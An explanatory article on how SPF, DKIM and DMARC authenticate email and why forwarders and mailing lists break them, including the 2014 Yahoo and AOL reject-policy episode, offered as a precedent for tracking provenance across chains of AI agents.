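# Email authentication through forwarders and mailing lists as a precedent for provenance in chains of AI agents

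## How a message, or an agent's output, passes through several hands

Email authentication is a group of methods for checking which organization is responsible for an email and whether anyone altered the message on its way. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the set of commands mail servers use to pass messages to each other, is more than forty years old. As Klensin (2025) writes in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, it has no mechanism to ensure that the stated originator of a message is real. Three later additions, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, partly address this problem. They work best when a message goes straight from the author's system to the reader's, and work less reliably when another system forwards or edits it along the way.

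Chains of AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with some independence, often by calling tools and other programs. When several agents work in sequence, each usually rewrites what it received, so the last one may act on text that the first one never produced. Provenance is checkable information about where content came from and what happened to it on the way. Email operators have worked on provenance for about two decades, across organizations that have no contract with one another, so their experience may offer a precedent.

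### Two examples

Alice works at a bank and has the address alice@bank.example. She sends a 12-line message with the subject "Budget" to a mailing list, team@lists.example. The list software puts "[team]" in front of the subject, adds a three-line footer and sends a copy to every subscriber, including Bob at bob@univ.example. Bob sees 15 lines under the subject "[team] Budget", and his mail program shows Alice as the author.

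In the other example, which is hypothetical, a research agent reads three documents and passes on their contents, a second agent summarizes them, and a third agent acts on the summary, say by placing an order. A different company runs each agent, and the company running the third may have only the summary.

Bob and the third company are in the same position. Each received a text from someone in the middle and wants to know how it relates to what the first party wrote.

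The two situations have begun to overlap. *Email authentication*, Archebelle-Smith's article for the mail provider Fastmail, describes AI assistants that read and summarize mail and sometimes act on it for their users. An assistant scanning an inbox for things to do may not check the sender's domain for an extra character that a careful person may spot.

### The path of one message

When Alice presses "send", her mail program connects to the bank's submission server, the machine that accepts new mail from the bank's own staff. She normally has to log in. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a username and password that the user enters when setting up the mail program. The login gives the bank some reason to think that the sender is Alice, but nothing in basic SMTP carries proof of it any further.

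The bank's server next looks up lists.example in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that translates domain names into the addresses of machines, to find which server takes mail for that domain. It connects to that server and issues three commands. MAIL FROM gives a return address, RCPT TO gives a recipient, and DATA introduces the message itself. Once the list's server replies that it has accepted the data, it must either deliver the message or report that it could not. Klensin calls this a formal handoff of responsibility, though the responsibility is only for delivery.

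Each such transfer is a hop, and any system between Alice's and Bob's is an intermediary. The receiver is Bob's server at univ.example, which checks the message and decides what to do with it.

Intermediaries differ in how much of a message they change. A plain relay adds a line of tracking information to the top and changes nothing else. A forwarder changes the delivery address. If Alice had written to an old address of Bob's at alumni.example, the server there could have put bob@univ.example in the RCPT TO command and left the return address and the text alone. Crocker (2009), in *Internet Mail Architecture*, observes that this small technical change has a large effect on meaning, because the recipient the author chose has now chosen another one. The author may not know that the message went to someone else.

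A mailing list also has to replace the return address with a list administrator's, since otherwise Alice would get an error report for every subscriber whose mailbox no longer works. Many lists edit the message too. Klensin treats software that makes such additional changes as taking delivery of one message and submitting a new one, rather than as transporting a message. Crocker agrees but adds that Bob still sees a message from Alice, even though the servers along the path treat the list's copy as a new message for which the list is responsible.

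Crocker considered how much an intermediary can change a message before it becomes a new one that needs its own identification number. He concluded that no objective test exists, but his guidelines are still useful. A message with a list tag added to the subject and some administrative text at the end is "probably the same message". After a translation, or the removal of offensive words, some recipients will think it the same and some will not. A digest that collects several messages is a new message. By these guidelines, Alice's budget note is more or less the same message after it passes through the list. A summary of three documents is further from its sources than a digest is, because a digest at least reproduces what it collects.

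### Two sender addresses

An email has two places for a sender's address, much as a paper letter has a return address on the envelope and a letterhead inside. The envelope sender is the address in the MAIL FROM command, which servers use for error reports and the reader normally does not see. The header From is the author address that the mail program displays, and it is sent inside the message, after the DATA command. The table follows both addresses through Alice's example, with an invented address for the list's administrator.

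| Hop | Envelope sender | Envelope recipient | Header From | Subject | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's mail program to bank.example | alice@bank.example | team@lists.example | alice@bank.example | Budget | 12 lines |
| bank.example to lists.example | alice@bank.example | team@lists.example | alice@bank.example | Budget | 12 lines |
| lists.example to univ.example | team-admin@lists.example | bob@univ.example | alice@bank.example | [team] Budget | 15 lines |

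On the last hop, the two sender addresses legitimately belong to different organizations. Klensin states the general rule that the addresses on the envelope have no inherent relationship to those in the header. Crocker calls the name of the MAIL FROM field misleading because the address there need not belong to the author or to whoever submitted the message. It only has to be the address where trouble reports should go.

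SMTP lets anyone write any address as the envelope sender or the header From. Plain SMTP has no step for checking either address against the identity of the connecting machine. A forger can therefore connect directly to univ.example and give alice@bank.example as both. According to Klensin, "fairly casual users" can forge a message well enough to fool a naive recipient, and a determined expert can produce a forgery that other experts will struggle to detect.

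Part of the reason is age, but openness was also a goal. Crocker considers it a core benefit of email that strangers can write to each other, and their servers can exchange the mail, without prior arrangement. A strict rule about sender addresses would also have stopped a lot of honest mail, such as letters an assistant sends on a director's behalf, mail from a company that wants its error reports to go to a special mailbox, and mailing list messages, which need the arrangement in the table's last row. For such reasons, Klensin describes attempts to keep users from entering addresses other than their own as "largely misguided" and looks to digital signatures on the message itself for strong assurance.

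### Hashes, signatures and published keys

A digital signature starts from a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody should be able to find a second text that matches it. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, often written as a string of 44 characters. A very small change in the text gives an unrelated value. For example, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) gives the SHA-256 value of an empty text, which begins "47DEQpj8", and that of a single line break, which begins "frcCV1k9".

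Because of this sensitivity, a hash can show that a message changed but not how much. The hash of Alice's 12 lines differs from the hash of Bob's 15, but Bob's server cannot determine from the two values alone whether the list added a footer or replaced every figure in the budget.

A hash alone also does not stop a forger, who can alter the text and compute a new hash. A signature addresses this with a pair of keys, which are mathematically linked large numbers. The signer publishes the public key, keeps the private key secret, and combines the private key with the hash to compute the signature. Anyone who has the public key can then confirm that the signature fits the hash and that the holder of the private key made it. In RSA, the method that Crocker and colleagues specify, the signer takes the hash in a standard padded form, *h*, and computes *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the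 remainder after division by *n*. The verifier computes *s*ᵉ mod *n* and checks that the result is *h*. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can work out the private number *d* from the public numbers *n* and *e*.

Bob's server still needs the right public key. The bank publishes its key in the DNS, where in principle only the owner of bank.example can publish records under that name. A key sent with the message would prove nothing, since a forger could enclose one too. The signature is in the message header and includes the domain name. Bob's server fetches the key from that domain's records, recomputes the hash from the text it received, and uses the key to check the signature against that hash.

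Crocker and colleagues stress that this arrangement needs no certificate authority, a trusted company that vouches for keys on the web. The arrangement also lets a domain publish several keys under separate labels. The bank can give a newsletter contractor its own key, or start signing with February's key while January's stays available for mail still in transit. But every check depends on the security of the DNS and on how well the bank guards its DNS records and private keys.

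### Four claims that are easy to confuse

If Bob's mail program marks a message as "verified", he could take that to mean any of four things.

A valid signature from bank.example shows that someone with the bank's key accepted some responsibility for the message. It does not show that Alice, the displayed author, wrote it. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Service Overview* (Hansen, Crocker and Hallam-Baker, 2009) states that a signature does not by itself authenticate the author address in the header, and that the signer chooses which domain name to sign with. So lists.example can add its own valid signature to a message that displays Alice as the author. Nor does a signature show that the domain sent the message to the person who received it, because anyone who receives a signed message can repost it to people the author never had in mind, and the signature will still verify.

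**This text is unchanged.** This guarantee covers the signed parts of the message from signing to checking. If the list signs its copy after adding the footer, Bob can establish that nobody altered those 15 lines after they left the list, but not what the list did to Alice's 12. Similarly, if the second company in the agent example signed its summary, the third company could be sure it had the summary exactly as the second agent wrote it, but not that the summary was faithful to the documents.

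Mail servers have long recorded which parties handled a message, in the "Received" lines that each server adds to the top. These lines help technicians trace faults, but they are weak evidence. Klensin and Murchison warn that they are easy to create and "do not warrant automatic trust". A forger can invent several earlier stops before handing the message to Bob's server, which then adds an accurate line above the invented ones. A more reliable record would be a chain of custody, in which each handler signs in order. Even then, a list of names would not show what each handler did to the text.

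No signature can establish that a message's content deserves belief. Hansen and colleagues note that if a message was untrustworthy when its author sent it, it will be "equally untrustworthy" after successful verification. Alice may have added up the budget wrongly, or a thief may be using her account. Archebelle-Smith writes that authentication confirms "domain identity, not intent", so a scammer who registers a convincing look-alike domain and configures it properly will pass.

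A verified domain gives a receiver a stable name to which it can attach a track record. Univ.example may have received years of good mail from bank.example and none from a domain registered yesterday, and it can treat the two accordingly. Hansen and colleagues separate that judgment from the signature check and treat it as a further service that each receiver builds or buys. The third company in the agent example needs such a judgment more urgently than Bob does, because its agent is about to spend money. The summary may come from the company it names, arrive intact and carry a complete list of handlers, and still be wrong because one of the three documents was wrong.

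## What SPF, DKIM and DMARC each check

Suppose Alice's message goes straight from the bank's server to univ.example this time, without passing through a mailing list. Bob's server can then run three checks. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks whether the connecting machine may use the return address on the envelope. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a signature over the body and parts of the header. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) compares the domains from the SPF and DKIM checks with the domain of the header From address, which is the one Bob sees.

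The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards in numbered documents called RFCs. RFC 7208 defines SPF, RFC 6376 defines DKIM, and RFC 9989, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), defines the current version of DMARC.

### SPF and the connecting machine

When a machine connects to Bob's server, the server receives the machine's IP address, the number that identifies it on the network. A forger can write any domain after MAIL FROM but cannot easily fake the IP address, because the server's replies have to reach the sending machine. SPF therefore relies on the IP address. A domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send mail with that domain in the envelope sender, and the receiver checks whether the connecting machine's address is on the list.

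The bank's list could be this DNS record:

```
bank.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/24 include:spf.mailer.example -all"
```

Bob's server checks the entries from left to right and stops at the first match. The `ip4` entry covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, where the bank runs its own mail servers. The `include` entry matches if the sending server's address passes the SPF check for mailer.example, a company that sends the bank's newsletter. The last entry, `all`, matches every address.

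The character in front of an entry determines the result when that entry matches. A minus sign means fail, "~" means softfail (probably not authorized), "?" means neutral, and no character means pass. If the newsletter company's own record is `v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.0/24 -all`, three connections would get the following results.

| Connecting address | `ip4` entry | `include` entry | `-all` | Result |
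|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.25, the bank's server | match | not reached | not reached | pass |
| 198.51.100.7, the newsletter company | no match | match | not reached | pass |
| 203.0.113.66, a forger | no match | no match | match | fail |

The newsletter company's record also gives a fail for the forger, but a fail inside an `include` only means "no match", so Bob's server moves on to the bank's next entry.

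An included record can include others, so a single message could set off a long series of DNS queries. RFC 7208 therefore allows at most ten entries that require a lookup in one evaluation, counting those in included records. The `ip4` and `all` entries don't count, and neither does the first query for the bank's record, so Alice's bank has a count of one. A company whose record includes six outside services, each of which includes one more record, has a count of twelve. An evaluation that goes over ten returns a permanent error. Evaluation stops at the first match, so an oversized record can pass a server listed near the beginning and return the error for one near the end. A contractor can also push a customer over the limit by adding lookups to its own record.

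SPF checks neither the header From nor the text of the message. Herr and Levine point out that any domain owner, "even a bad actor", can publish an SPF record and get a pass. A forger can therefore use their own domain on the envelope and still display Alice's address to Bob.

An SPF pass is also less informative when the domain's list of permitted addresses is broad. According to Herr and Levine, lax enforcement led many domain owners to publish records with extremely broad ranges of addresses. A strict record can cause receivers to reject genuine mail. Bob's server can evaluate SPF as soon as it has the envelope, and if the record ends in `-all`, some receivers reject a failing message at that point, before they see the DKIM signature that could have shown it to be genuine.

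### DKIM signatures

DKIM attaches a domain to the message itself, so it does not matter which machine delivers it. The signature is in a header field of its own. Alice's message to Bob might have this header, in which the values of `bh=` and `b=` are invented and cut short:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
    d=bank.example; s=nov2026; h=from:to:subject:date;
    bh=Xk3vTq...; b=Qm9tLw...
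From: Alice <alice@bank.example>
To: Bob <bob@univ.example>
Subject: Budget
Date: Tue, 10 Nov 2026 09:30:00 +0000
```

The bank's server produces the signature in four steps.

1. It converts the body to a standard form, a step called canonicalization, and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. This body hash goes into `bh=`.
2. It chooses which header fields to sign and lists their names in `h=`. The header From has to be one of them.
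3. It converts those fields to a standard form, puts them in the order of the list, and adds the DKIM-Signature field itself, complete except that `b=` is still empty.
4. It hashes the text from step 3, computes the signature from that hash with the bank's private key, and puts the signature into `b=`.

The signature covers the body indirectly, because the text in step 3 contains `bh=`. If a forger changes a figure in the budget, the body no longer matches `bh=`. If the forger then updates `bh=` to match, the signature in `b=` no longer matches the text that was signed.

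To verify the message, Bob's server takes the signing domain from `d=` and the selector, the label of one particular key, from `s=`. It combines the two into a DNS name and fetches the public key:

```
nov2026._domainkey.bank.example.  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBg..."
```

The receiver then hashes the body it received and compares the result with `bh=`. It also rebuilds the header text from step 3 and uses the public key to check `b=` against it. The two comparisons let technicians see whether the body or the header has changed. The signature is invalid if either comparison fails or if the bank has withdrawn the key by leaving `p=` empty. Crocker and colleagues advise receivers to treat a message with only invalid signatures like one with no signature.

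Canonicalization is needed because mail servers sometimes make small changes to spacing and line breaks that would otherwise change the hash. The bank chooses one of two methods for the header and one of the same two for the body, and the `c=` value names both choices.

With "simple", the header fields must arrive exactly as the bank sent them, and the body may differ only in the number of empty lines at the end. With "relaxed", both servers first convert header field names to lower case, join wrapped header lines, reduce each run of spaces or tabs to one space and drop spaces at the ends of lines.

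| Change on the way | "simple" | "relaxed" |
|---|---|---|
| `Subject: Budget` becomes `SUBJECT:  Budget` | signature fails | signature verifies |
| A line of the body gains a space at its end | signature fails | signature verifies |
| The body gains two empty lines at its end | signature verifies | signature verifies |
| One figure in the budget changes | signature fails | signature fails |

DKIM's "relaxed" and "simple" body canonicalization methods produce different body hashes (`bh=`) even for a message with no body, because "relaxed" leaves nothing to hash and "simple" leaves one line break.

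The bank also decides how much of the message to sign. If it left `subject` out of `h=`, anyone along the way could rewrite the subject and the signature would still verify. The bank can also list `from` twice when the message has only one such field, so that the signature fails if someone inserts a second. The body hash normally covers the whole body, including attachments, although the optional `l=` tag lets a signer cover only the beginning.

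The DKIM signature covers the `To` field above but not the envelope, which includes the address in the RCPT TO command, so an attacker can replay a signed message to other recipients. The `d=` domain also need not match the domain in the header From, so a spammer who owns bulk.example can validly sign a message that displays Alice's address.

### DMARC and the displayed author

After these two checks, Bob's server may have a domain from the envelope and one or more from signatures, and Bob normally sees none of them. DMARC compares them with the domain in the header From field. Herr and Levine acknowledge that this is an odd field to rely on, since forging it has always been trivial. They say DMARC uses it because readers identify the author by it and because it is the only identifier in the message that the email format requires.

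Let *f* be the domain in the header From, *m* the domain of the envelope sender and *d* the signing domain of a DKIM signature. If the owner of *f* has published a DMARC record, the rule is:

**DMARC passes if and only if (SPF passes for *m*, and *m* is aligned with *f*) or (a DKIM signature by *d* verifies, and *d* is aligned with *f*).**

A message can have several DKIM signatures, and DMARC passes if at least one of them verifies and is aligned. If *f* has no DMARC record, the result is "none" rather than "fail".

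Alignment has two modes. In strict mode the two domains must be identical. In relaxed mode they need only share an organizational domain, which is roughly the highest name the organization controls. So mail.bank.example aligns with bank.example in relaxed mode but not in strict mode, and bulk.example doesn't align with bank.example in either. The domain owner chooses the mode separately for SPF and DKIM. The default is relaxed, and Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners have found it sufficient.

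The conditions inside each pair of parentheses must hold for the same domain, so an SPF pass for bulk.example and a broken signature from bank.example do not produce a DMARC pass. But because of the "or", a message can fail SPF and still pass DMARC through its signature. Herr and Levine recommend that domain owners set up both. The working group that wrote the new version had "a lively discussion" about removing SPF from DMARC and did not reach agreement.

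Alice's message passes in both ways. It arrives from 192.0.2.25 with alice@bank.example as the envelope sender, so SPF passes for bank.example. The signature by bank.example verifies. Both domains are identical to the one in the header From. Bob's server records this in a field at the top of the message:

```
Authentication-Results: univ.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bank.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=bank.example header.s=nov2026;
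    dmarc=pass header.from=bank.example
```

This field is unsigned text, and a forger could have inserted a similar one earlier. So Bob's mail program can rely on the field only if it can confirm that Bob's own server wrote it.

### Policies and reports

The bank's DMARC record tells receivers what the bank would like them to do when a message fails:

```
_dmarc.bank.example.  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=quarantine; rua=mailto:dmarc@bank.example"
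```

With `p=none`, the bank expresses no preference. With `p=quarantine`, it tells receivers it considers a failing message suspicious, and a receiver might put it in the spam folder. With `p=reject`, it tells them it considers any failure a clear sign that the use of its name is not valid.

DMARC's three policies, `none`, `quarantine` and `reject`, are requests to the receiver. A receiver may accept a message that fails DMARC or block one that passes, and RFC 9989 forbids rejecting mail solely because of `p=reject`. If a DNS error interrupts the check, the message neither passes nor fails, and the receiver has to decide how to handle it without the policy.

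The `rua=` address is for aggregate reports, which receivers should send at least once a day. They summarize where messages using the bank's domain came from and whether they passed. The bank may learn from them that someone is forging its name, or that a forgotten server in a branch office sends unsigned mail. Herr and Levine therefore advise owners to begin with `p=none`, read the reports and fix their own mail before asking for a stricter policy. This process may take many months.

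Domain owners can use the `ruf=` tag to request a second type of report, which describes individual failed messages. Most receivers refuse to send these reports because they could reveal private mail.

### What RFC 9989 changed

RFC 9989 replaced RFC 7489 in May 2026 and moved DMARC from an informational document to the IETF's standards track. The basic rule for passing is the same, and records still begin with `v=DMARC1`. The largest technical change is in how a receiver finds the organizational domain.

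Domain names do not show where one organization ends and another begins. The last two parts of mail.bank.example belong to one bank, but co.uk is a zone in which thousands of unrelated organizations register names. Under RFC 7489, receivers used a public suffix list, a file of all such zones. The standard did not specify which list to use or how often to update it, so two receivers with different lists could judge the same message differently.

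RFC 9989 replaces the list with a series of DNS queries called the DNS Tree Walk. Suppose that a message displays an author at uk.retail.bank.example. Bob's server looks for DMARC records at these names, in this order:

```
_dmarc.uk.retail.bank.example
_dmarc.retail.bank.example
_dmarc.bank.example
_dmarc.example
```

If the receiver finds records at both retail.bank.example and bank.example, it normally picks the name with the fewest parts, so the organizational domain is bank.example. The retail division can change this by putting a new tag, `psd=n`, in its record, which declares retail.bank.example an organizational domain and ends the search there. Under relaxed alignment, a signature by bank.example would then no longer count for mail from uk.retail.bank.example. The operator of a zone such as "co.uk" can publish `psd=y`, which places the organizational domain one level below the zone.

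An attacker could exploit the Tree Walk by sending mail from domains with hundreds of parts, forcing the receiver to make a query for each one. RFC 9989 therefore limits each walk to eight queries. For names with more than eight parts, the receiver queries the full name, then skips to the last seven parts. Herr and Levine chose eight because the longest domains they saw in use had seven parts.

Several smaller tags also changed. Domain owners can now use `np=` to set a separate policy for nonexistent subdomains, which forgers can otherwise invent freely. The `pct=` tag, which owners used to ask receivers to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing mail, is now historic. It is replaced by a test switch, `t=y`, which owners use to ask receivers to apply the next weaker policy, so that "reject" becomes "quarantine" and "quarantine" becomes "none". Two little-used reporting tags, `rf=`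 and `ri=`, are also historic.

### Four hard cases

In each of these cases, someone sends Bob a message that Alice did not write.

| Case | Envelope domain *m* | Signing domain *d* | Header From domain *f* | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike domain | banc.example | banc.example | banc.example | pass | pass | pass |
| Hijacked account | bank.example | bank.example | bank.example | pass | pass | pass |
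| Unrelated signature | bulk.example | bulk.example | bank.example | pass | pass | fail |
| Shared mail service | bank.example | no signature | bank.example | pass | none | pass |

The scammer who registers banc.example owns it, so the three passes are correct. They show that banc.example authorized the message, but Bob misreads the name as "bank". Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address visually similar domains. It does not address the display name either, which is the free text before the address. A message from `"Alice, bank.example" <x9@banc.example>` also passes, and Bob may see only the part in quotation marks.

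The thief who has taken over Alice's account logs in with her password, and the bank's server signs the message as it would any other. DMARC validates only the domain, not the part of the address before the "@", so a colleague at the bank could also pass as Alice if the submission server let staff use one another's addresses. Bob's server can't detect either impostor from DNS records, so the bank has to protect its logins and check who may use which address.

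DMARC needs alignment to catch unrelated signatures. The spammer's message passes both SPF and DKIM for bulk.example, and a reader who saw only those two results could think it came from Alice. DMARC fails because bulk.example is not aligned with bank.example. The bank's legitimate newsletter would fail for the same reason if the company sending it used its own domain on the envelope and in its signature. Herr and Levine note that domain owners have no generally accepted way to publish a list of outside signers. The bank has to give the company a key under bank.example instead, or let it use an envelope address there.

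The last case follows from the bank's SPF record, which authorizes every machine in the newsletter company's range. If the company does not control which return addresses its customers use, another customer can send mail as alice@bank.example from the same machines. SPF passes, the domains are aligned and DMARC passes without a signature. Herr and Levine suggest putting a "?" in front of such an entry, as in `?include:spf.mailer.example`. SPF then returns neutral for those machines, and the newsletter needs a valid signature by the bank to pass DMARC. This fix works only if the bank knows that the company does not control its customers' return addresses.

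### The strength of DKIM keys

A DKIM signature proves little if someone other than the bank has the private key or can work it out. robin (2026), in *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time*, collected DKIM records for the million most popular domains and found 96 that still use keys generated by faulty software. Between 2006 and 2008, the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, could generate only 32,768 different keys of each type on a given kind of machine. Anyone can try them all to find the private key for one of these domains, then sign mail as that domain. The 96 include a major standards organization and a government's healthcare department. DKIM does not require owners to replace old keys.

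The same scan found 18 private keys that their owners had published in the DNS, presumably by mistake. These numbers are probably too low, because an outsider usually has to guess the selectors under which a domain publishes its keys.

Short keys are a more common weakness. An attacker who can split the public number *n* into its prime factors can compute the private key. RFC 8301, a 2018 update to DKIM, requires signers to use at least 1024 bits, recommends 2048, and forbids receivers to accept shorter keys than 1024 bits. Even so, robin counted 386 keys under 768 bits and another 2,122 between 768 and 1023 bits. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that researchers working with the AI model Claude factored an 896-bit number in September 2026, so some of these keys are within reach of known methods.

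The weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 are relevant to DKIM keys in use, but they do not yet make it practical to forge DKIM signatures. One of them lets an attacker forge a signature with less computation after sending the signer about four billion chosen inputs. According to Antipov, that attack does not apply to a signer that computes the hash itself, as a DKIM signer does.

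The other is more relevant because it concerns factoring keys in bulk, and anyone can collect DKIM's public keys from the DNS. After a preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one 1024-bit key, breaking each further key would take about one-thirtieth as much. So far this is a calculation, and nobody has implemented the method. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure, as *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports.

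Some large senders, including the email service Resend, still sign with 1024-bit keys. Resend plans to move to 2048-bit keys after an advisory from the US National Security Agency, according to *Resend Moves DKIM to 2048-Bit Keys; Existing Domains Need DNS* (Touil, 2026). Resend has not set a date, and each existing domain will need a change to its DNS records.

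## How forwarders and mailing lists break the checks

Alice's message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC when the bank's server delivers it straight to univ.example. If another organization's server handles it first, SPF, DKIM or both can fail, even though nobody on the path acted dishonestly. Whether DMARC then fails depends mostly on whether that server edited the message.

### One message over four routes

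The bank can deliver the message directly. Alice can instead write to Bob's old address, bob@alumni.example, whose server forwards his mail and keeps her return address on the envelope. Some forwarders replace the return address with one of their own, using a convention called the Sender Rewriting Scheme (SRS). Alice can also write to the mailing list.

| Route | Envelope domain at Bob's server | SPF | Does the envelope domain align with bank.example? | The bank's DKIM signature | DMARC |
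|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery | bank.example | pass | yes | verifies, aligned | pass |
| Plain forwarding | bank.example | fail | yes, but SPF failed | verifies, aligned | pass |
| Forwarding with SRS | alumni.example | pass | no | verifies, aligned | pass |
| Mailing list | lists.example | pass | no | fails | fail |

With plain forwarding, the alumni server connects to Bob's server from an IP address that is not in the bank's SPF record, so SPF fails. The bank can't solve this by adding the address, because it doesn't know which correspondents forward their mail or through which machines. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, call broken authentication at forwarders a "structural gap" in DMARC. Here, though, the alumni server changed nothing that the bank signed, so the signature verifies and DMARC passes. Bob's server can still reject the message if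 it acts on an SPF fail alone. If the bank had not signed its mail, the forwarded copy would fail DMARC.

SRS addresses the SPF failure. The alumni server replaces Alice's return address with one like this:

```
SRS0=Xr7k=5D=bank.example=alice@alumni.example
```

The new address contains the old one, so the alumni server can pass an error report back to Alice. "5D" is a coded date that lets the server refuse old addresses. "Xr7k" is a short hash that the server computes with a secret key, so that strangers can't make up such addresses and relay mail through it. SPF now passes, but for alumni.example, which is unrelated to the domain Bob sees. SRS therefore gets mail past receivers that reject on SPF alone, but it doesn't help the mail pass DMARC. *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (RFC 7960; Martin, Lear and colleagues,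 2016) concludes that SPF can't produce a DMARC pass after forwarding, whether the forwarder keeps the envelope sender or replaces it, which leaves DKIM as the only way to pass.

The mailing list breaks DKIM too. Below, a minus sign marks what the bank signed and a plus sign marks what Bob received in its place or in addition:

```
  From: Alice <alice@bank.example>
- Subject: Budget
+ Subject: [team] Budget

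  (Alice's 12 lines)
+ --
+ team mailing list
+ To leave, write to team-leave@lists.example
```

The tag adds seven bytes to the subject, which is part of the header text the bank signed, so the `b=` check fails. The footer adds 68 bytes to the body, counting line endings, so the body hash no longer matches `bh=`. Either change alone would invalidate the signature.

The list's copy passes SPF for lists.example, and if the list adds its own DKIM signature, that verifies too. DMARC still fails because neither check authenticates a domain that aligns with bank.example.

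### Other edits that break signatures

Two IETF documents describe how these checks fail. *DKIM and Mailing Lists* (RFC 6377; Kucherawy, 2011) deals with lists, and Martin and colleagues deal with every kind of indirect route. The table applies some of their cases to Alice's signature, which covers the From, To, Subject and Date fields and the whole body.

| Change on the way | Typical source | The bank's signature |
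|---|---|---|
| New header fields with the list's name and unsubscribe address | mailing list | verifies |
| New Reply-To field that directs answers to the list | mailing list | verifies, because the bank did not sign that field |
| Subject tag | mailing list | fails |
| Footer, disclaimer or advertisement | mailing list, company mail gateway | fails |
| Large attachment replaced by a link | mailing list | fails |
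| HTML converted to plain text | mailing list | fails |
| Links rewritten to guard against malware | security filter | fails |
| Accented text converted to another encoding | relay | fails |
| Date in a nonstandard format corrected | relay | fails |
| Recipient's domain renamed after a takeover | gateway | fails |

Bob can't see several of these changes. If a relay re-encodes accented text, the message looks the same on screen, but its DKIM signature fails even under the "relaxed" setting. A signature therefore survives plain forwarding only if the forwarder's software leaves the bytes unchanged. Kucherawy similarly notes that a mailing list that passes messages through unmodified today may start changing them after a software upgrade.

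Some legitimate mail is sent without an aligned signature. Martin and colleagues mention scanners and security cameras that send mail in their owner's name, and calendar programs that let a guest change a meeting and then send the update as if it came from the organizer. A message may also go through both a mailing list and a forwarder, as when a student subscribes to a list with a university address that forwards everything to a personal account.

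### Yahoo and AOL in April 2014

For years a broken signature did little harm because most receivers treated the message as unsigned and delivered it anyway. Strict DMARC policies then gave receivers a reason to refuse such messages.

In the spring of 2014, criminals who had secretly collected data on who knew whom were sending phishing messages to millions of people in the names of acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015), by the industry group DMARC.org, describes the campaign as very effective. On April 4, Yahoo changed the DMARC policy of yahoo.com to `p=reject`. Bird's *Yahoo's Bold Move Changing DMARC Policy from Report to Reject* quotes Yahoo executive Jeff Bonforte as saying that no other major email provider had gone that far for its users. DMARC was still a draft, but Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo had already implemented it.

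The policy worked against the phishing. According to DMARC.org, Yahoo reported that attempts to pose as Yahoo Mail accounts were "nearly stopped in their tracks" overnight. AOL faced a similar attack and adopted the same policy on April 22, and DMARC.org reports the same result there. In *AOL sets DMARC p=reject*, Taggart (2014) told other list operators that the policy covered aol.com and aim.com but not many of the smaller domains AOL hosted. The reports of success come from the companies and the group behind the standard, but a sharp drop is plausible because the forgers had neither Yahoo's keys nor its servers.

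By Monday, April 7, the effect on mailing lists was clear. John Levine, who later co-edited RFC 9989, ran a list for his church. When one member posted from a yahoo.com account, Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself rejected the list's copies. Levine (2014) described "a blizzard of bounces" in *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's*. He stressed that the lists had done nothing wrong and that DMARC was applying the policy Yahoo had chosen.

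People who never wrote from a Yahoo address lost their subscriptions, in four steps:

1. A Yahoo user posts to the list. The list adds its tag and footer and sends out copies with the user's address still in the header From.
2. The server of another subscriber, say Bob, finds that the copy fails DMARC and that yahoo.com has published `p=reject`. It refuses the copy.
3. The list software records a failed delivery for Bob's address, just as it would if Bob had closed his mailbox.
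4. After a few posts from Yahoo users, Bob's count of failures reaches the list's limit, and the software suspends or deletes his subscription.

A message quoted by Haisley (2014), in *Emails from yahoo members, are getting rejected by yahoo, "Service Unavailable"*, explains the process this way for Mailman, a widely used list program. The programs could not detect that Bob's address still worked. *Executive summary of DMARC issues*, written for Mailman users, states that no known host distinguished DMARC refusals from other delivery failures.

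This was foreseeable, since Kucherawy had described the same sequence three years earlier for an older policy scheme, Author Domain Signing Practices. Levine also recalled a similar episode from a few years before, caused by an overly strict implementation of that scheme.

The surviving numbers come from individual lists:

- One Mozilla list had three Yahoo subscribers. Its administrator, Gerv, had to go through the subscriber list and restore mail for 40 to 50 people by hand.
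- The list for developers of curl, a data transfer program, automatically removed about 50 addresses in a day in June 2014, according to *excessive bounces* (2014).
- Posts from Yahoo users over about a day triggered action against nearly 300 subscriptions at NANOG, a North American group of network operators, in October 2014. The administrators restored all the subscriptions that the software had disabled.
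- A list host with many subscribers saw tens of thousands of refusals in the first days and blocked all posts from Yahoo addresses, as its operator wrote in *problems with DMARC* (2014).

Nobody can add these cases up to a total, and administrators who noticed the problem could reverse the removals. But the cases show that the damage was out of proportion to the number of Yahoo users on a list. The affected subscribers also used a wide range of mail domains. Haisley's list includes Hotmail, Comcast, AT&T and a city government, and Sapiro (2014) added AOL, MSN and others.

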